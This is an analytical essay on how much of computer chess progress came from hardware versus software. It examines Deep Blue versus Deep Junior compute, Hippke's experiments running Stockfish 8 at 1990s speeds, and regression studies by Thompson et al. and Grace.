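On the other hand, no chess program keeps a processor at its peak rate, so using the peak rate for Deep Junior understates the gain. If Deep Junior averaged one instruction per cycle instead of two, it used 7.6 billion instructions per second, and the gain would be almost 200-fold. A figure based on Deep Blue's sustained search speed should be compared with a sustained rate for Deep Junior, but nobody seems to have published that rate.

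Positions per second offer a way to see where the factor of 100 comes from. Rediff's *Kasparov crushes Deep Junior* (2003), a Reuters report, gives Deep Junior's speed as 3 million moves per second, presumably meaning positions. Dividing the instruction rates by the search speeds gives the work per position:

Deep Blue: 1.5 trillion ÷ 200 million = 7,500 instructions per position

Deep Junior: 15 billion ÷ 3 million = 5,000 instructions per position, at most

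gain: (200 million ÷ 3 million) × (7,500 ÷ 5,000) = 67 × 1.5 = 100

Most of the gain therefore comes from searching fewer positions, and the conversion to instructions contributes a factor of only 1.5. The conversion factor is the uncertain one, rising to 2 if we assume 10,000 instructions per position for Deep Blue and to 8 if we assume 40,000.

Deep Junior's figure of 5,000 is plausible for a program that did a lot of work on each position. It corresponds to about 2,500 clock cycles per position, two to five times as many as the fastest commercial program of early 1997 used on a Pentium Pro, although a Pentium 4 usually did less work per cycle than a Pentium Pro.

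### The gain with other figures for Deep Blue

The table repeats the division with the other published speeds for Deep Blue. The 2 and 8 TIPS figures are Hsu's lower and higher counts of instructions per position, multiplied by 200 million positions per second.

| Figure for Deep Blue | Figure for Deep Junior | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 11.38 billion FLOP/s (LINPACK) | 15 billion instructions/s | 0.76 |
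| 126 million positions/s (1997 match average) | 3 million positions/s | 42 |
| 200 million positions/s | 3 million positions/s | 67 |
| 1.5 TIPS (the chapter) | 15 billion instructions/s | 100 |
| 2 TIPS | 15 billion instructions/s | 133 |
| 3 TIPS (Moravec) | 15 billion instructions/s | 200 |
| 8 TIPS | 15 billion instructions/s | 533 |
| 40 TIPS (peak) | 15 billion instructions/s | 2,667 |

The results for the same two machines and twelve games range from an apparent loss to a more than 2,000-fold gain. The loss can be dismissed because it is based on a LINPACK score that leaves out the chess chips. The largest figure at least compares two peak rates, but it depends on Hsu's maximum of 40,000 instructions per position.

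Anderson's slides list 40 trillion operations per second for Deep Blue and 15 billion instructions per second for Deep Junior's server. The ratio is 2,667, but Anderson doesn't calculate it. He concludes instead that the contributions of hardware and algorithms "may be difficult to quantify, even when all necessary data are available".

The position counts need no conversion, but the two programs distributed their searches differently. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Junior* quotes Amir Ban, the program's main author, on how it searched in the late 1990s. Junior's depth counter advanced in half-plies, so a reported depth of 12 guaranteed only about six plies on every line. The program used the rest of its effort to extend selected lines, and it searched some others half a ply less deeply. Deep Blue also extended important lines, but it began from a search of about 12 plies. Deep Junior needed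 fewer positions partly because it guaranteed less depth, but comparing position counts treats the whole reduction as a gain.

### Were the two machines equally strong?

The claim relies on Kasparov's results to establish that Deep Blue and Deep Junior were equally strong. He lost to Deep Blue 3.5–2.5 and drew 3–3 with Deep Junior. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the 1997 match, puts his rating at 2820, and Deep Blue's performance rating was about 2875. Kasparov was rated 2847 in 2003, so Deep Junior's even score gives it a performance rating of 2847. On these results, Deep Blue was about 30 points stronger.

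Six games are too few to establish a difference that small. If the games are treated as independent, the wins, draws and losses imply a standard error of 80 to 100 points for each performance rating and about 130 for the difference between them. Deep Junior could easily have been 100 points stronger than Deep Blue, or 150 weaker.

Deep Blue Jr. searched at a seventh to a tenth of the full machine's speed and was perhaps 175 points weaker, which makes each doubling of speed worth 50 to 60 points. At that rate, the standard error of 130 points corresponds to roughly a factor of four to six in computing. One standard error either way therefore puts the hundredfold gain between about 20-fold and about 500-fold, before allowing for any uncertainty in the instruction counts.

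The match could easily have ended differently. FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003) reports that Kasparov won the first game, Deep Junior won the third, and the other four were drawn. Kasparov had the better position for most of the third game, according to *Kasparov - Deep Junior, New York, 2003*, but he let his advantage slip and then overlooked a check that refuted his combination. If he had drawn that game, he would have won the match, and Deep Junior's performance rating would have been about 2790.

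The score also partly reflects human decisions, which an instruction count would not include. In the last game, Deep Junior's team declined Kasparov's draw offer, then offered a draw themselves a few moves later. Bushinsky told ChessBase that the team consulted the grandmaster Boris Alterman on such decisions, and that they changed both the program and its opening moves during the match.

Deep Junior faced harder conditions in one respect. Kasparov had a six-month-old copy of the program to practise against and many of its published games, whereas IBM had shown him no Deep Blue games before the 1997 match. An equal score against a better-prepared opponent suggests a somewhat stronger machine.

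Kasparov thought Deep Junior was stronger than Deep Blue. In ChessBase's *'Deep Junior is clearly better than Deep Blue'* (2003), he says he went through the six games of 1997 with Junior and found that it performed better everywhere except at two critical moments, where he suspected that people had helped Deep Blue. This is weak evidence, because using Junior to judge the moves favours Junior, and Kasparov set aside the two moments that counted most against his conclusion. He also had a long-standing quarrel with IBM.

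Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, had less reason to be partial. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer (2018), *Man Versus Machine*, he describes analysing the same games on a laptop with Fritz, another commercial program. Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when the choice depended on deep calculation, and usually a slightly better one when it depended on positional judgement. Kramnik was preparing for a match planned for 2001, so he reached this view before Deep Junior had played Kasparov. He also believes that Kasparov was much the stronger player in 1997 and lost because of nerves. If so, Deep Blue's performance rating overstates its strength.

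Chess programmers were having the same argument. Vincent, a contributor to the Computer Chess Club forum, wrote in 2002 that the biggest difference between Deep Blue and newer programs was evaluation, not search depth, and that Deep Blue's pawn mistakes were by then too bad to take seriously. Judgements like these all suggest that Deep Junior was at least as strong, but they come from reviewing past moves, and nobody can check them with more games. IBM dismantled Deep Blue without letting it play other grandmasters or programs, as Kasparov (2003) complains in *Deep Junior Makes the Fight Worth It*.

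It is also unclear how much computing Deep Junior needed to draw the match, because the result shows only that the server it used was sufficient. Bushinsky doubted that the two-processor machine his team had at home would have done much worse, and he thought that eight processors would have made little difference. If half the server's speed would have been enough, every gain in the table calculated from the server's instruction rate would double.

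### What happened in six years

Part of the factor of 100 is the difference between two designs of the same period, one built around fixed circuits and the other around a programmer's need to save instructions. The chapter describes the gain as progress in chess algorithms between 1997 and 2003, but those are only the dates of the two matches. Deep Junior was developed separately from Deep Blue, although popular accounts sometimes call it Deep Blue's successor. Ban began writing chess programs in 1985, Bushinsky joined him in 1993, and Junior won the world microcomputer championship in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory. Some of the methods that made Junior efficient therefore already existed when Deep Blue played.

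Faster hardware also helped PC programs catch up. The Pentium Pro that Hsu's team used in early 1997 could execute at most 540 million instructions per second, and Deep Junior's server could execute 28 times as many. Isolating the progress in software would require comparing the Junior of 1997 with the Junior of 2003 on the same computer. Later experiments with other engines come closer to this. *Measuring hardware overhang*, for example, estimates how modern Stockfish would play on a processor from 1994.

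In 2003, Deep Junior drew with Kasparov on a server with a peak of about 15 billion instructions per second. Six years earlier, he had narrowly lost to Deep Blue, whose chips would have taken 2 to 8 trillion instructions per second to emulate. By that measure, Deep Junior used 130 to 530 times less computing. Well-written software would probably have needed 0.3 to 2 trillion instructions per second to play as well as Deep Blue, which puts the saving between 20 and 130 times. This second range is closer to what the chapter meant by better algorithms, and a hundredfold gain is near the top of it. Both ranges assume that the two machines were equally strong, and neither is a rate of progress over the six years.

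## Stockfish 8 slowed to the speed of 1990s computers

Anyone can test how well a modern chess program that runs on ordinary processors would have played on a 1990s PC by giving it less time for each move. Hippke, a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong, did this in 2020 and again in 2021 with Stockfish 8, a version from 2016 with a handcrafted evaluation. Hippke first estimated that it would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486 processor from 1994, and later that it would have needed a PC from 1997. Stockfish's results were nearly the same in both experiments, but Hippke changed how he measured the speed of the old computers.

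He was trying to measure hardware overhang, which is existing computing power that no software is yet good enough to exploit.

### Twelve halvings

In the 2020 experiment, Hippke limited the number of nodes Stockfish could search and played it against slower copies of itself and a series of older engines. He then used old benchmark results to match each node limit to a processor speed in MIPS, and each speed to a year. Stockfish's rating fell below 2850, roughly Kasparov's rating, at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 runs at 70 MIPS.

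Hippke (2021) describes the second experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He started from Stockfish 8's rating of 3302 on an Athlon 64 processor, taken from the CCRL, a rating list compiled from games between engines. The games allowed 15 minutes for 40 moves, or 22.5 seconds a move, which is enough to search 17.5 million nodes at 777,000 nodes per second. Hippke then played Stockfish against a copy with half as much time and subtracted the rating difference to get the slower copy's rating. He repeated this until the engine was searching only about 4,300 nodes a move.

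| Nodes per move | Elo | Loss from the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 4.4 million | 3268 | 20 |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 28 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,100 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273,100 | 3030 | 67 |
| 136,500 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34,100 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17,100 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The losses are uneven even though Hippke played 1,000 games per match in the second half of the experiment, up from 100. Interpolating between 68,300 and 136,500 nodes puts a rating of 2850 at about 83,000 nodes per move, a number of positions Deep Blue searched in less than half a millisecond. The noise makes little difference to this estimate, because a straight line across the three halvings from 273,100 to 34,100 nodes gives the same answer.

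### Why Hippke gave up MIPS

The 2020 results run from 139,814 MIPS down to 4.3. From 17,476 down, the same numbers appear in the 2021 table, but as thousands of nodes per move, and the ratings beside them mostly differ by less than 30 points between the two years. In effect, the 2020 conversion treated one MIPS as a thousand nodes per move, while the 2021 conversion used speeds measured by running Stockfish on old PCs.

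Using the measured speeds, Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC. Chess programs of the period reached that level on PCs in about 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the Swedish list of chess computers, against 2851 for Kasparov, according to the research project AI Impacts. Better software would therefore have reached Kasparov's level at most about 10 years sooner, and Hippke wrote that the earlier version had given a figure closer to 15.

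He prefers nodes because a measured speed already includes effects such as slow memory, which a general rating in MIPS or FLOP can miss. The number of clock cycles that Stockfish needs for one node shows how large these effects are:

cycles per node = clock cycles per second ÷ nodes per second

| Processor | Clock | Nodes per second | Cycles per node | Time for 83,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
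| 386DX | 33 MHz | 1,000 | 33,000 | 83 s |
| Pentium | 75 MHz | 6,200 | 12,100 | 13 s |
| Pentium III | 500 MHz | 127,000 | 3,900 | 0.65 s |
| Athlon 64 | 2,200 MHz | 721,000 | 3,050 | 0.12 s |

The Athlon's clock is 67 times as fast as the 386's, but the Athlon searches 721 times as many nodes per second. Scaling down the Athlon's search speed by clock rate alone would give the 386 10,800 nodes per second, nearly eleven times its actual speed.

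One cause is word size, the number of bits a processor handles at once. Stockfish represents sets of squares as 64-bit numbers. The Athlon 64 can combine two such sets with one instruction, but the other three processors have to work on each half separately. Some operations, such as finding the next occupied square, also need extra instructions to join the halves.

Another is cache, a small, fast memory that reduces the time the processor spends waiting for main memory. The 386 has none on the chip, and later processors have progressively more. The forum thread *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?* includes a test on a Pentium II running at 133 MHz with its cache switched off. Stockfish 7 searched about 6,000 nodes per second, or one node every 22,000 cycles. That is almost six times as many cycles per node as on the Pentium III, a closely related design.

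Newer processors also complete more instructions per cycle. A 386 takes at least two cycles for a simple instruction, whereas a Pentium can finish two instructions in one cycle and a Pentium Pro three. Figures for Crafty in *harware vs software advances*, another forum thread, help isolate the effect of processor design, because both machines were 32-bit. Crafty searched 30,000 nodes per second on a 133 MHz Pentium, or 4,400 cycles per node, and 75,000 nodes per second on a 200 MHz processor of the Pentium Pro type, or 2,700 cycles per node.

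A MIPS rating reflects instructions per cycle but reflects little of word size or how a particular program uses memory. Hippke compared two processors' MIPS ratings with their search speeds. An AMD Ryzen 1800 rated at 304,510 MIPS searched 14.4 million nodes per second with Stockfish 9, or 47 nodes per second for each MIPS. A 150 MHz Pentium rated at 282 MIPS searched 5,626 nodes per second, or 20 for each MIPS. (Hippke's comment swaps these two ratios, but his conclusion is correct.) Converting through MIPS therefore overstates the Pentium's speed by a factor of 2.4. Near 2850 Elo, where each halving of speed lowers Stockfish's rating by about 105 points, that is an error of 130 points.

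The Ryzen's rating of 304,510 MIPS is a benchmark score, like the Dhrystone figure for Deep Junior's server, not a plausible count of instructions. To reach it, each of the eight cores would have to complete more than ten instructions per cycle at 3.6 GHz, which is more than they can do.

Recent processors can now be compared with a better benchmark, SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, which is part of a standard suite of processor tests. It times Stockfish itself as it searches a list of positions to a fixed depth on one thread. But it uses a 1,600 MB table for storing positions, so no PC of the 1990s could run it.

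### Errors in the measured speeds

The speeds for the two oldest processors in the table match those that hammerklavier (2017) measured with Stockfish 6 in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*. Hippke lists them as results for Stockfish 8, but hammerklavier could not get any version after Stockfish 6 to run on these machines. Changes between the versions could alter both the number of nodes per second and the value of each node.

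Measurements for the 486 differ more widely. For a 33 MHz model, hammerklavier first reported 1,000 nodes per second, reached only after three minutes. A later summary in hammerklavier's thread gives about 2,000. A contributor to *Stockfish Handicap Matches* (2020) cites about 4,000 for a 66 MHz model. Yet an AMD processor of the same family, running at 133 MHz, reached only 1,400 to 2,000. These results imply between 16,500 and 95,000 cycles per node.

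The 150 MHz Pentium in Hippke's comparison was likewise slower than the 75 MHz Pentium in his table, presumably because the Stockfish version or compiler settings differed. hammerklavier found that a version compiled for the Pentium ran much faster than one compiled for the 386. Hippke allows for an error of "a factor of a few" when he matches speeds to years before 2000.

All these tests also run code written for much newer machines. In the *Oldies* thread, Steve Maughan recalls that two chess programs of 1991, M-Chess and Rex Chess, searched about 1,000 nodes per second on a 16 MHz 386SX. That is 16,000 cycles per node, half as many as Stockfish needed on the faster 386DX. The older programs did different work at each node than Stockfish does, but they were also written for machines of that kind. Hippke thinks adapting Stockfish to old hardware might make it another few times faster, which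 would increase the lead he measured.

### Thinking time

The playing strength at each of these node rates depends on how long the program may think per move. Searching 83,000 nodes requires a speed of 3,700 nodes per second at 22.5 seconds a move, but only 460 at the 180 seconds typical of a championship game, so the choice of thinking time changes the required computer speed by a factor of eight.

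At 1,000 nodes per second, the 386 searches 22,500 nodes in 22.5 seconds, which corresponds to about 2550 on Hippke's scale, the level of a strong master. In 180 seconds it searches 180,000 nodes, which corresponds to about 3000, the level of a world champion.

This makes the date of 1997 hard to reconcile with Hippke's own figures. He lists the 75 MHz Pentium under 1995, and in 22.5 seconds it would search 139,500 nodes, enough for a rating of nearly 2980. Interpolating between the Pentium and the 386 he lists under 1989 shows PCs becoming fast enough for a rating of 2850 in 1993. With 180 seconds a move, the 386 was already more than fast enough in 1989.

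The longer time is probably fairer, because the programs on the Swedish list also had about three minutes a move. Stockfish's lead, measured against Rybka in 2006, would then be at least 17 years instead of 10. At 22.5 seconds it would be about 13. Measuring nodes directly is better than estimating them from MIPS, but the measurements don't justify the reduction from 15 years to 10. The first estimate may not have been 15 years either, since Hippke's summary in 2020 was "slightly more than 10 years".

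### Old and new programs on one machine

Playing two programs on the same computer avoids the conversion between processors. In Hippke (2021), *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing time (uncertainty range 30 to 35) as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Comparing node counts would have been misleading, because Stockfish 13 evaluates positions with a small neural network and does more work per node.

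Over the same eight years, processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points when given eight times as much computing. Hippke compares this gain with two estimates of the full gap between the versions, 379 points on the CCRL and 631 in the Stockfish team's tests, and concludes that hardware accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the progress and software for the rest.

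The smaller gap fits the 32-fold result better. An eightfold increase added 189 points, or 63 per doubling. At that rate, a 32-fold increase, which is five doublings, would add about 315 points, or fewer if returns diminish. The 32-fold increase was enough to make the two versions equally strong, so they are very unlikely to have been 631 points apart in these games. Hardware's share was therefore probably half or a little more.

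Hippke also tried a comparison across a longer period, playing a recent Stockfish against Rebel 6.0, a leading program of the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. Based on the programs' ratings, he expected about one draw in every 2,199 games. Because Stockfish played without a handicap, the match did not measure the efficiency gain.

Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, reports on the smartphone match that Regan mentions. The phone won four games and drew two against Deep Shredder 10, a 2006 program running on a four-core desktop PC, with 15 minutes a side plus 10 seconds per move. The PC was fifty times faster than the phone, measured by the time Komodo took to search 20 plies on each machine, but the older Deep Shredder may have gained less from the modern PC than Komodo did.

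In the *Oldies* thread, a contributor tried an even larger handicap, giving Stockfish 1/2400 of its normal thinking time to imitate a 486. It still scored 27.5 out of 40 against Zappa 1.1, an engine rated 2604, which corresponds to a rating of 2722, give or take 90 points. But the games allowed only a minute each, plus a second per move, so the intended thinking time was about a thousandth of a second per move. The contributor later found that the most extreme settings hardly differed from one another in short games, which suggests that Stockfish was using more time than intended. Its efficiency gain over Zappa was therefore probably well below 2,400-fold.

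### The strength at which programs are compared

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had offered prizes of up to $10,000 for experiments of this kind. His *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) proposes two matches. In the first, the old program runs on the hardware of its day, and the experimenter measures how little compute the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter measures how much compute the old program needs to keep up. Christiano expected different answers because programmers design for the computers they have. The result of the second match reflects both improvements that would have helped at any speed and ones that help only on fast machines.

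Christiano later used Hippke's graphs to estimate the first result. He concluded that a team with modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship, which Fritz won, with about 50 times less computing. He chose Stockfish 8 to exclude later versions whose neural networks took a lot of computing to train. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware looks several times more important than software at the 1995 standard of play.

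At the 2015 standard of play, the order reverses and software accounts for nearly all of the improvement, because old programs gain so little from faster computers that they can't practically reach that standard.

Hippke's table shows why the standard matters so much. Suppose a new idea makes Stockfish 100 points stronger at a given number of nodes. At the top of the table, halving the computing four times lowers the rating by only 97 points, so the idea is equivalent to about 16 times as much computing. At the bottom, one halving lowers it by 335 points, so the same 100 points are equivalent to only 1.2 times as much.

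This also helps explain why the two comparisons give different rates of improvement. Efficiency rose 50-fold in the 21 years from Fritz to Stockfish 8, doubling every 3.7 years, and 32-fold in the eight years from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13, doubling every 1.6 years. Software may have improved faster in the later period, but the second comparison was also at a much higher standard of play, where each rating point takes more computing to match.

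The Stockfish developers add to the effect by testing changes in very fast games on modern processors. According to Alayan's *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020), they care about performance at 200,000 nodes per move and above. Stockfish 8 matches Kasparov's rating at only 83,000. A program tuned for 83,000 nodes per move might therefore do better than Stockfish at that speed, so Christiano's factor of 50 may be too low.

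### How far to trust the ratings

Memory is the smallest of the problems. Hippke gave Stockfish 1 GB in 2020, whereas a typical 486 had 4 to 8 MB, as a contributor to *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* recalls. But so short a search needs little memory, because Stockfish stores a position in about 10 bytes and 83,000 positions therefore take less than 1 MB. Fitting the program and the operating system into the rest of the 486's memory would have been harder, and hammerklavier used 48 MB for the tests on the 486.

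The short games are a bigger concern for the 32-fold result. Each game between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 lasted 30 seconds or less. Hippke strongly expects the result to hold in longer games, but he didn't test it. With more time, both the rating gap between the versions and the rating gain from each doubling should shrink, so the factor could move either way.

Self-play, in which a program plays copies or other versions of itself, can exaggerate differences in strength. This is why the two figures for the rating gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 differ by a factor of 1.7. If Hippke's halvings exaggerated the rating losses by the same factor, Stockfish 8 would need only about 23,000 nodes to keep a rating of 2850.

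Ratings from self-play can also drift by hundreds of points. In the forum thread *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026), John Kominek describes an experiment in which each version of Stockfish played only itself once the searches exceeded about 262,000 nodes. Stockfish 10's rating climbed past 4000, while the rating of Stockfish 15.1, a much stronger program, levelled off near 3600. Hippke's 2020 experiment is somewhat reassuring because it included other engines and gave 2831 at the point where the 2021 table has 2802.

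Another test, by Alayan, found a steeper decline. It reports that Stockfish loses 130 points when cut from 520,000 nodes to 260,000, and another 180 when cut to 130,000. Hippke found losses of 67 and 53 points over nearly the same range. With Alayan's figures for those two steps, Stockfish needs about 170,000 nodes for a rating of 2850, twice Hippke's figure. Together with the correction for self-play, this gives a range of 23,000 to 170,000 nodes for that rating, a factor of about seven.

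An engine rating of 2850 may also not be equivalent to Kasparov's. Kai Laskos, replying to Alayan, warns that rating gaps between engines can be almost twice as large as the gaps the same engines would show against top grandmasters. He estimates that Stockfish at 5,000 nodes per second would play at 2700 or better against people in tournament games. In three minutes it would search 900,000 nodes, which Hippke's table rates at about 3175. This is consistent with Laskos's figure, which is a minimum, but the true human rating could be several hundred points below the engine rating. If so, matching Kasparov would take far more than 83,000 nodes and a faster PC than a 386.

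## Long histories of chess programs that count positions as compute

Experiments like Hippke's compare a few programs at a time. Other researchers have compared chess programs from several decades to estimate how many Elo points each increase in computing power added. Their estimates can also convert a rating gain into an equivalent amount of computing. The longest of these histories measures computing power in positions searched per second, so a position searched by Deep Blue's chips counts the same as one searched by a PC.

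### Positions per second as the axis

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, study chess alongside Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. The chess programs they cover range from Alex Bernstein's of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ones from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other. They describe computing power as the number of operations a processor can perform, and measure it in billions of floating-point operations per second for Go and weather forecasting. For chess, they instead use positions per second, on a logarithmic scale.

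A straight line fitted to 31 programs gives:

Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log10(positions per second)

Each tenfold increase in speed goes with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. Speed accounts for 88 percent of the variation in ratings, and Thompson and colleagues attribute the rest to other factors, including better algorithms. A typical program's rating is still 180 points off the fitted line, which is equivalent to a 5.6-fold difference in speed.

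The paper counts Deep Blue at 200 million positions a second and doesn't adjust for the work its chips did on each position. It dates Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov to 1996, but this is the speed of the 1997 machine. The table compares the line with the speeds and ratings of Deep Blue and two later programs, Deep Junior and Stockfish. The ratings for Deep Blue and Deep Junior are performance ratings from their matches against Kasparov, and those for Stockfish are on the CCRL scale.

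| Program | Positions per second | Rating on the line | Rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | 3087 | 2875 | −212 |
| Deep Junior, 2003 | 3 million | 2645 | 2847 | +202 |
| Stockfish 8 on an Athlon 64 | 777,000 | 2503 | 3302 | +799 |
| Stockfish 8, slowed to Kasparov's level | 3,700 | 1942 | 2850 | +908 |

Deep Blue played about 200 points worse than the line implies for its speed, and Stockfish 8 played at least 800 points better. A program on the line would need to search 1.5 billion positions a second to reach a rating of 3302, about 2,000 times Stockfish's speed on the Athlon. Some of Stockfish's lead over the line may arise because engine ratings can run several hundred points above human ones. But the axis doesn't account for thinking time, and Stockfish had only 22.5 seconds a move, against about three minutes in championship games.

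AlphaZero fits the line even less well. At 60,000 to 80,000 positions a second, its rating on the line would be about 2250, far below that of the Stockfish version it beat. Thompson and colleagues mention AlphaZero in a footnote as an exception.

### When the work per position changes

A programmer can change the work per position without changing the hardware, and this can raise or lower the measured compute. Suppose a programmer speeds up the evaluation code without changing its results, so the program searches twice as many positions on the same computer. If the rating rises by 73 points, all of that gain counts as computing power, although only the software improved.

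Now suppose the programmer makes the evaluation more thorough, which halves the speed but still raises the rating by 50 points. If positions count as compute, the program has lost half its computing power and should have dropped 73 points. The apparent software gain is 123 points, more than twice the real one. Only an improvement that leaves the speed unchanged, such as better pruning, is attributed entirely to software, as it should be.

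Thompson and colleagues recognise that a program can use extra computing to look further ahead or to evaluate positions better. But they measure computing power by counting positions, so using more computation to evaluate each position better looks like a loss of computing power.

The missing adjustment is large for Deep Blue. Emulating its chips would take 10,000 to 40,000 instructions per position, while a fast PC program of 1997 used at most 1,500 to 3,900. Counting each Deep Blue position as 2.6 to 27 PC positions would move Deep Blue to the right on the axis and increase its shortfall from 212 points to between 310 and 560. These figures are rough because a line refitted in instructions would have a different slope, but Deep Blue would look less efficient than it does now.

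The paper also compares Deep Blue with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but by counting processors instead of positions. It treats each of AlphaGo's 2,248 chips as 16 processors, for a total of about 36,000, or 75 times Deep Blue's 480. It also assumes that chips had become 100 times better, which gives AlphaGo 7,500 times as much computing power. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that this may be far too low, since a single TPU has about 65,000 multipliers. But Deep Blue's processors were special-purpose chess chips, so the estimate could also be too high.

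### What the 88 percent means

The 88 percent measures how closely ratings follow speed, not hardware's share of the progress in chess. If speed and software both improved steadily, ratings would follow speed closely even if software had caused much of the progress.

The paper estimates that speed grew by 38 percent a year, or 0.14 powers of ten, and ratings by 37.6 points a year. It gives the total growth in speed as a hundred million-fold in one passage and 140-fold in another, but only the first is consistent with 38 percent a year since 1957. If a tenfold increase in speed were worth 120 points and better software added 21 points a year, faster search would contribute 17 points a year and the total would be 38, close to the paper's estimate. A line fitted to these hypothetical programs would have a slope of about 270 points per tenfold increase in speed and would explain nearly all the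 variation in ratings, even though software contributed more than half the gain.

The real data are vulnerable to this problem because the year alone accounts for 88 percent of the variation in speed. Anything else that improved steadily between 1957 and 2019 would also fit the ratings well.

Thompson and colleagues defend their causal reading mainly with evidence from outside the regression. Engineers in all five fields have run experiments showing that more computing improves results, and the owners of these systems have paid heavily for it, which they would be unlikely to do without a benefit. The paper's one caveat for chess is that spending on hardware has fallen since 1997, so teams may have been less careful to prove that extra computing was worth the money.

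This defence shows convincingly that faster search improves play, which few people doubt, but it doesn't establish by how much. The paper cites a 1995 estimate by the Deep Blue team of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, and treats it as similar to its own 242. Speed grew by 0.14 powers of ten a year, so it accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points gained each year if a tenfold increase is worth 242 points, and 28 if it is worth 200. With the lower estimate, the share left for other improvements rises from 10 percent to 26 percent. Part of the increase in speed also came from better code.

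The paper's appendix tests whether changes in speed go with changes in rating, since speed and rating could appear related just because both rose over time. The slope falls to 93 points per tenfold increase in speed, with a standard error of 55, and changes in speed explain only 3 percent of the variation in rating changes. The paper notes that this test is strict, because programmers may need time to take advantage of new hardware. The test is also too noisy for us to learn much about chess from it, with a typical error of 1,767 points, about three quarters of the rise in ratings since 1957.

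### Subtracting hardware's share

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) estimates how much software improved chess programs by subtracting hardware's estimated contribution from the total gain, which was about 50 rating points a year over four decades. The result depends on how many points a doubling of hardware speed is worth and how often that speed doubled.

One estimate comes from Belle, a chess machine that the computer scientist Ken Thompson built in the 1970s. He played versions of Belle against each other that were meant to differ only in speed. Each extra ply of search added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and fewer above 2000. David Levy and Monroe Newborn, who reported the experiment, estimated that one more ply takes six times the speed. These figures give 77 points per doubling of speed, close to the 73 from the regression over positions.

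Levy and Newborn also found that the best programs gained 200 rating points for each ply that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Grace finds this implausible because it would leave almost no room for software progress. Most of those programs were already rated above 2000, where an extra ply should have been worth less. Later results show that software can matter a good deal. On equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006.

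The Swedish rating list, which changed its test computers in 2008, gives a much lower estimate. The new computers had processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average rating rose by 120 points. From tests of Rybka, Grace attributes 30 to 60 points to each doubling of the number of processors and about 30 to the 64-bit system. That leaves 0 to 30 points for doubling the speed. The figure that circulates on chess forums for doubling processor speed is 60 points, at least twice as much, though Grace calls the results close to the forum figures.

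The table shows how much of the 50 points a year is left for software if hardware doubles every 18 months or every two years, the common versions of Moore's law.

| Elo per doubling of speed | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (2008 hardware change, upper end) | 30 | 35 |
| 60 (chess forums) | 10 | 20 |
| 77 (Belle) | −2 | 11 |

Estimates of software's share of the progress range from slightly below zero to 70 percent. Grace concludes that they are "very noisy" but consistent with hardware accounting for about half. Across all six fields in Grace's report, algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, a range that AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats "with low confidence".

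This method doesn't need positions per second, so an evaluation that takes more compute can't distort it in the same way. But it assumes that a doubling adds the same number of rating points to every program, and any error in that assumption becomes an error in the software share. In Hippke's measurements, halving Stockfish 8's search lowered its rating by anywhere from 14 to 335 points.

*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes the nearly straight rise in ratings from 1963 to 2011 as a corollary of Moore's law, and leaves software out of the explanation. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with search depth, so exponentially faster computers gain depth, and strength, at a steady rate. This is a reasonable explanation of why the line is straight, but it can't show that hardware produced the whole slope, because steady software improvements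 would also produce a straight line.

*The relative importance of hardware and software progress: evidence from computer chess* (Adamczewski, 2022) compares engines at a fixed clock speed. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), Adamczewski found that hardware was roughly twice as important as software in explaining historical progress. At 50 points a year, that ratio would give about 33 points for hardware and 17 for software. This split agrees fairly well with the forum figure of 60 points per doubling, if hardware doubled every 22 months.

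However, fixing the clock speed removes only part of the hardware's contribution, because newer processors also do more per cycle. If two engines ran on different processors at the same clock speed, any gain from doing more per cycle would be counted as a software improvement, and the two-to-one ratio would understate hardware's role.

### Turning Elo back into computing

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use the relation in the other direction. They study how research effort turns into better technology, with Stockfish from 2013 to 2024 as one of their cases. They needed its progress as a saving in computing, so they converted its rating gains with the formula:

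efficiency multiplier = exp(rating gap ÷ 142.987)

The constant, 142.987, comes from the Stockfish project's data on how many Elo points a speedup is worth. Since 142.987 × ln 2 ≈ 99, every gain of about 99 points counts as a doubling of efficiency. The speedup is a saving in running time, so this conversion doesn't assume that all positions take the same work.

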